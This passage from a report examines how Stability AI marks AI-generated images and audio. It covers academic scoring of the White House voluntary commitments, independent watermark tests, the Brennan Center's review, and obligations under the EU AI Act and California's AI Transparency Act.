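Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories, producing 480 scores. A company earned a point only if its own published material showed it had met the indicator. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. They read blog posts, technical reports and policies, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for anything they had missed.

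Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, noting a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so much of the scoring was still open to interpretation. The team blamed this partly on the vague wording of the commitments.

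Stability AI scored 11 out of 30 overall, or 36.7%, against an average of 53%. Only Apple did worse, with 13%, while OpenAI came top with 83%. Commitment 5 was one of Stability AI's better results:

| Part of commitment 5 | Points | Reason given by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Marking visual content | 1 | Stability AI integrated Content Credentials into its API |
| Marking audio | 0 | They found no relevant evidence |
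| Detection tools | 1 | Stability AI integrated Content Credentials into its API |
| Work with industry peers | 1 | Stability AI collaborated with the CAI and worked on adopting the C2PA standard |

### What three out of four means

Fourteen of the 16 companies scored 100% on this commitment, but the researchers gave eight of them, including Anthropic and Cohere, full marks by default because their main models don't generate images or audio.

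That leaves eight companies with something to mark. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI scored 100%, Stability AI scored 75%, and Apple scored zero because it had announced a plan to label images but had not shown that it did so. Stability AI was second from last among the companies that commitment 5 affects in practice. However, each indicator is worth 25 percentage points, so a single yes-or-no decision separates Stability AI from the leaders.

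The zero for audio is open to question. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon the audio point because its flagship Nova models produce no sound. The flagship they chose for Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 3.5, produces no sound either, so the same rule would have given Stability AI four out of four. The zero is still fairer in substance, because Stability AI also sold a music generator and the researchers found nothing about how it marked the music.

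In a transparency report published after the cutoff, Stability AI said that it tagged WAV audio from its API, but this does not show that the score of zero was wrong at the time. The company's reply to the Brennan Center on 21 January 2025, three weeks after the cutoff, described signed metadata on images and video from the API and did not mention audio. Stability AI may have started tagging audio after that, or it may already have been doing so but left it out of the reply.

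The point for visual content rests on the company's November 2023 announcement about its API, made almost a year before Stable Diffusion 3.5 came out. That model is available both through the API and as a download. The researchers tested whether a company marked visual content from "any" of its publicly available models, so marked files from the API were enough to pass, and unmarked images from downloaded models did not lower the score. The score therefore doesn't show whether commitment 5 covers downloadable weights.

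The detection point is the hardest to defend. Wang and colleagues required a company to develop tools that verify whether content came from its own systems, but the integration they cited for Stability AI only writes a record into a file, which someone else's software has to read. Amazon earned its point with an API that detects its own watermark, and OpenAI with a tool that estimates whether DALL-E 3 made an image.

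The point for working with peers was generous too, since adopting a standard is different from helping to develop one. But the White House asked companies to work with others only "as appropriate", which is an easy requirement to meet.

Small changes to the scoring rules would change Stability AI's score considerably. Without the detection point, the company would have two out of four, and if the visual point also required marks on images from the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, it would have one. If the researchers had instead treated audio as they did for Amazon and changed nothing else, it would have all four.

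### Relying on what companies publish

Wang and colleagues scored companies only on their own disclosures and did not generate or test any images. They acknowledged that companies had promised public reports only under commitment 6, so a company could be keeping its other promises without saying so. They defended the method on the grounds that the commitments were public and high-profile, and that companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They also considered it fairer, because each company could control its score by deciding what to publish. They added that most companies could probably disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

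This is a good defence of the zeros, because a company that marks its audio can publish a paragraph saying so and ask for the point. It is a weaker defence of the points awarded, because nobody checked that the API attached the metadata as described. The researchers recognised the general problem and recommended that future commitments require disclosures that outsiders can verify.

### A test of actual images

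Rijsbosch and colleagues tested images from 50 popular generators and found machine-readable marks in the output of 19. For each generator they made at least two images, usually one of a PhD student and one deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then checked for metadata, C2PA credentials and two invisible watermarks with public detectors: Google's, and the one from the open library that Stability AI used for SDXL.

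Their sample included DreamStudio, Stability AI's web app for making pictures, where they recorded an invisible watermark but no C2PA metadata. By early 2025, the company was describing almost the reverse. It said that files from its API carried signed metadata, and it no longer mentioned a watermark.

DreamStudio is a separate product from the API, so the two accounts can both be true. The app may have run on older software that still added the watermark, which would be consistent with Stability AI losing the watermark when it moved to a newer API. The finding itself is somewhat uncertain because the researchers accepted either a detected mark or a company's documentation as evidence of watermarking. However, they archived their images, so anyone can rerun the detector on the DreamStudio pictures. The missing metadata also merits follow-up, because a customer would reasonably expect the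 company's own app to mark images at least as well as its API.

The results for open models were worse. Rijsbosch and colleagues tried Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and SDXL through the demonstration tool on Hugging Face and found no marks on any image. Seven other apps in the sample listed Stable Diffusion or a model derived from it among their models. Two of these marked some of their images and five marked none. These results are unsurprising, because other people's software could easily leave the watermark out. The sample was small, but it is better evidence of what reached the public than the marking step in the original code.

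### The Brennan Center's review

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed a different promise, the Munich election accord of February 2024. It singled out Stability AI for citing its CAI membership as evidence of work across the industry without describing any concrete initiative or contribution. Wang and colleagues had given the company a point for much the same relationship. The two reviews applied different tests to different pledges, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but the Brennan Center's complaint shows how little detail supported that point.

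The Brennan Center did not test files either. According to its methodology, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), it accepted companies' written claims as truthful and did not check them against outside information. Before writing to Stability AI in December 2024, it looked for material on the company's progress under the White House commitments and listed "No materials found". Stability AI replied at some length about its safety work but did not mention a detection tool or marks for downloadable models.

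### What rivals do

Several of Stability AI's rivals use metadata and a watermark together. OpenAI does, according to its help pages. In a January 2025 reply to the Brennan Center, Amazon said it puts an invisible watermark in pictures and video from its Nova models and adds C2PA metadata to the pictures. Rijsbosch and colleagues found both a watermark and metadata for Google's Gemini, and C2PA metadata on images from Le Chat, the assistant from the French company Mistral.

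When a file has both metadata and a watermark, software may still recognise it after the metadata is lost. Stability AI's latest detailed account describes only C2PA metadata, which puts the company's API behind rivals that use both.

These comparisons are all between hosted services. Black Forest Labs, which also publishes image models for download, is a fairer comparison for Stability AI's open weights. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that the company used the same open watermarking library as Stability AI, yet they found no marks on images from its FLUX.1-dev model when they ran it on Hugging Face. Unmarked output is evidently a wider problem with open models, but that does not explain why Stability AI stopped including a watermark in its own code.

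### The European marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty covers companies outside the EU that offer their systems there, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Systems already on the market may have longer to comply, so an unmarked file from the autumn of 2026 would not by itself prove a breach.

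How far this reaches Stability AI depends on the difference between a system and a model. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that Article 50 applies only to systems, and that a model becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. On their analysis:

- **DreamStudio** is a system, and Stability AI is responsible for marking its output.
- **Apps built on the API** are usually the responsibility of the customer who builds them. The customer can rely on marks that Stability AI has already added.
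- **Apps built on downloaded weights** are likewise the responsibility of whoever builds them.

The researchers argue that regulators could treat a ready-to-use API as a system, which would move more of the duty to companies like Stability AI. Open-source systems get no exemption from Article 50, but this makes little difference if the company has released only a model. EU lawmakers in effect separated systems from models, and Stability AI could use much the same distinction to argue that commitment 5 doesn't cover its downloadable weights.

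The European Commission also offers a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they are complying. Stability AI is not on the list of signatories that the European Commission (2026) updated on 18 November. OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Black Forest Labs and the picture agency Getty Images had signed the section on marking. The Commission also allowed makers of AI models to sign that section if they could help system builders comply, so Stability AI could have signed on behalf of its open models. According to the European Commission's guidance, a company that signs must accept every commitment in the section.

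Not signing breaks no law and is weak evidence about what a company does. Adobe and Amazon had not signed either, and both have done a lot of work on marking. But signing would have committed Stability AI to specific measures, and its public record contains few.

### California's rules

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) is stricter in some ways, but it may not apply to Stability AI. It covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. Stability AI does not appear to publish a figure that would show whether it passes that threshold. It is also unclear whether people who run a downloaded model on their own computers would count as users of the company's system.

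The California Legislature's amendment, the *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), delayed the law's start from January to August 2026. Companies above the threshold must now provide a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio. According to the CalMatters summary of the amendment, the disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. Metadata alone would be unlikely to meet that standard.

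Covered companies must also pass these duties on to anyone who licenses their systems. The National Law Review reports that a company has 96 hours to revoke a licence once it knows the licensee is leaving out the disclosures, and each violation carries a penalty of $5,000 a day. Stability AI's summary of its licence for Stable Diffusion 3.5 has no rule about keeping marks, so the company would probably have to add one if the law covers that model. It would also need to supply a mark for licensees to keep, because its current code does not include one.

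From 1 January 2027, California will also prohibit platforms that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering ones that do not add the required disclosures. This could affect Stability AI because it publishes its models on Hugging Face, although the question of whether a model counts as a system may come up again. The rules may change before then. TechInformed reports that lawmakers are considering amendments that would rewrite several of the law's requirements.
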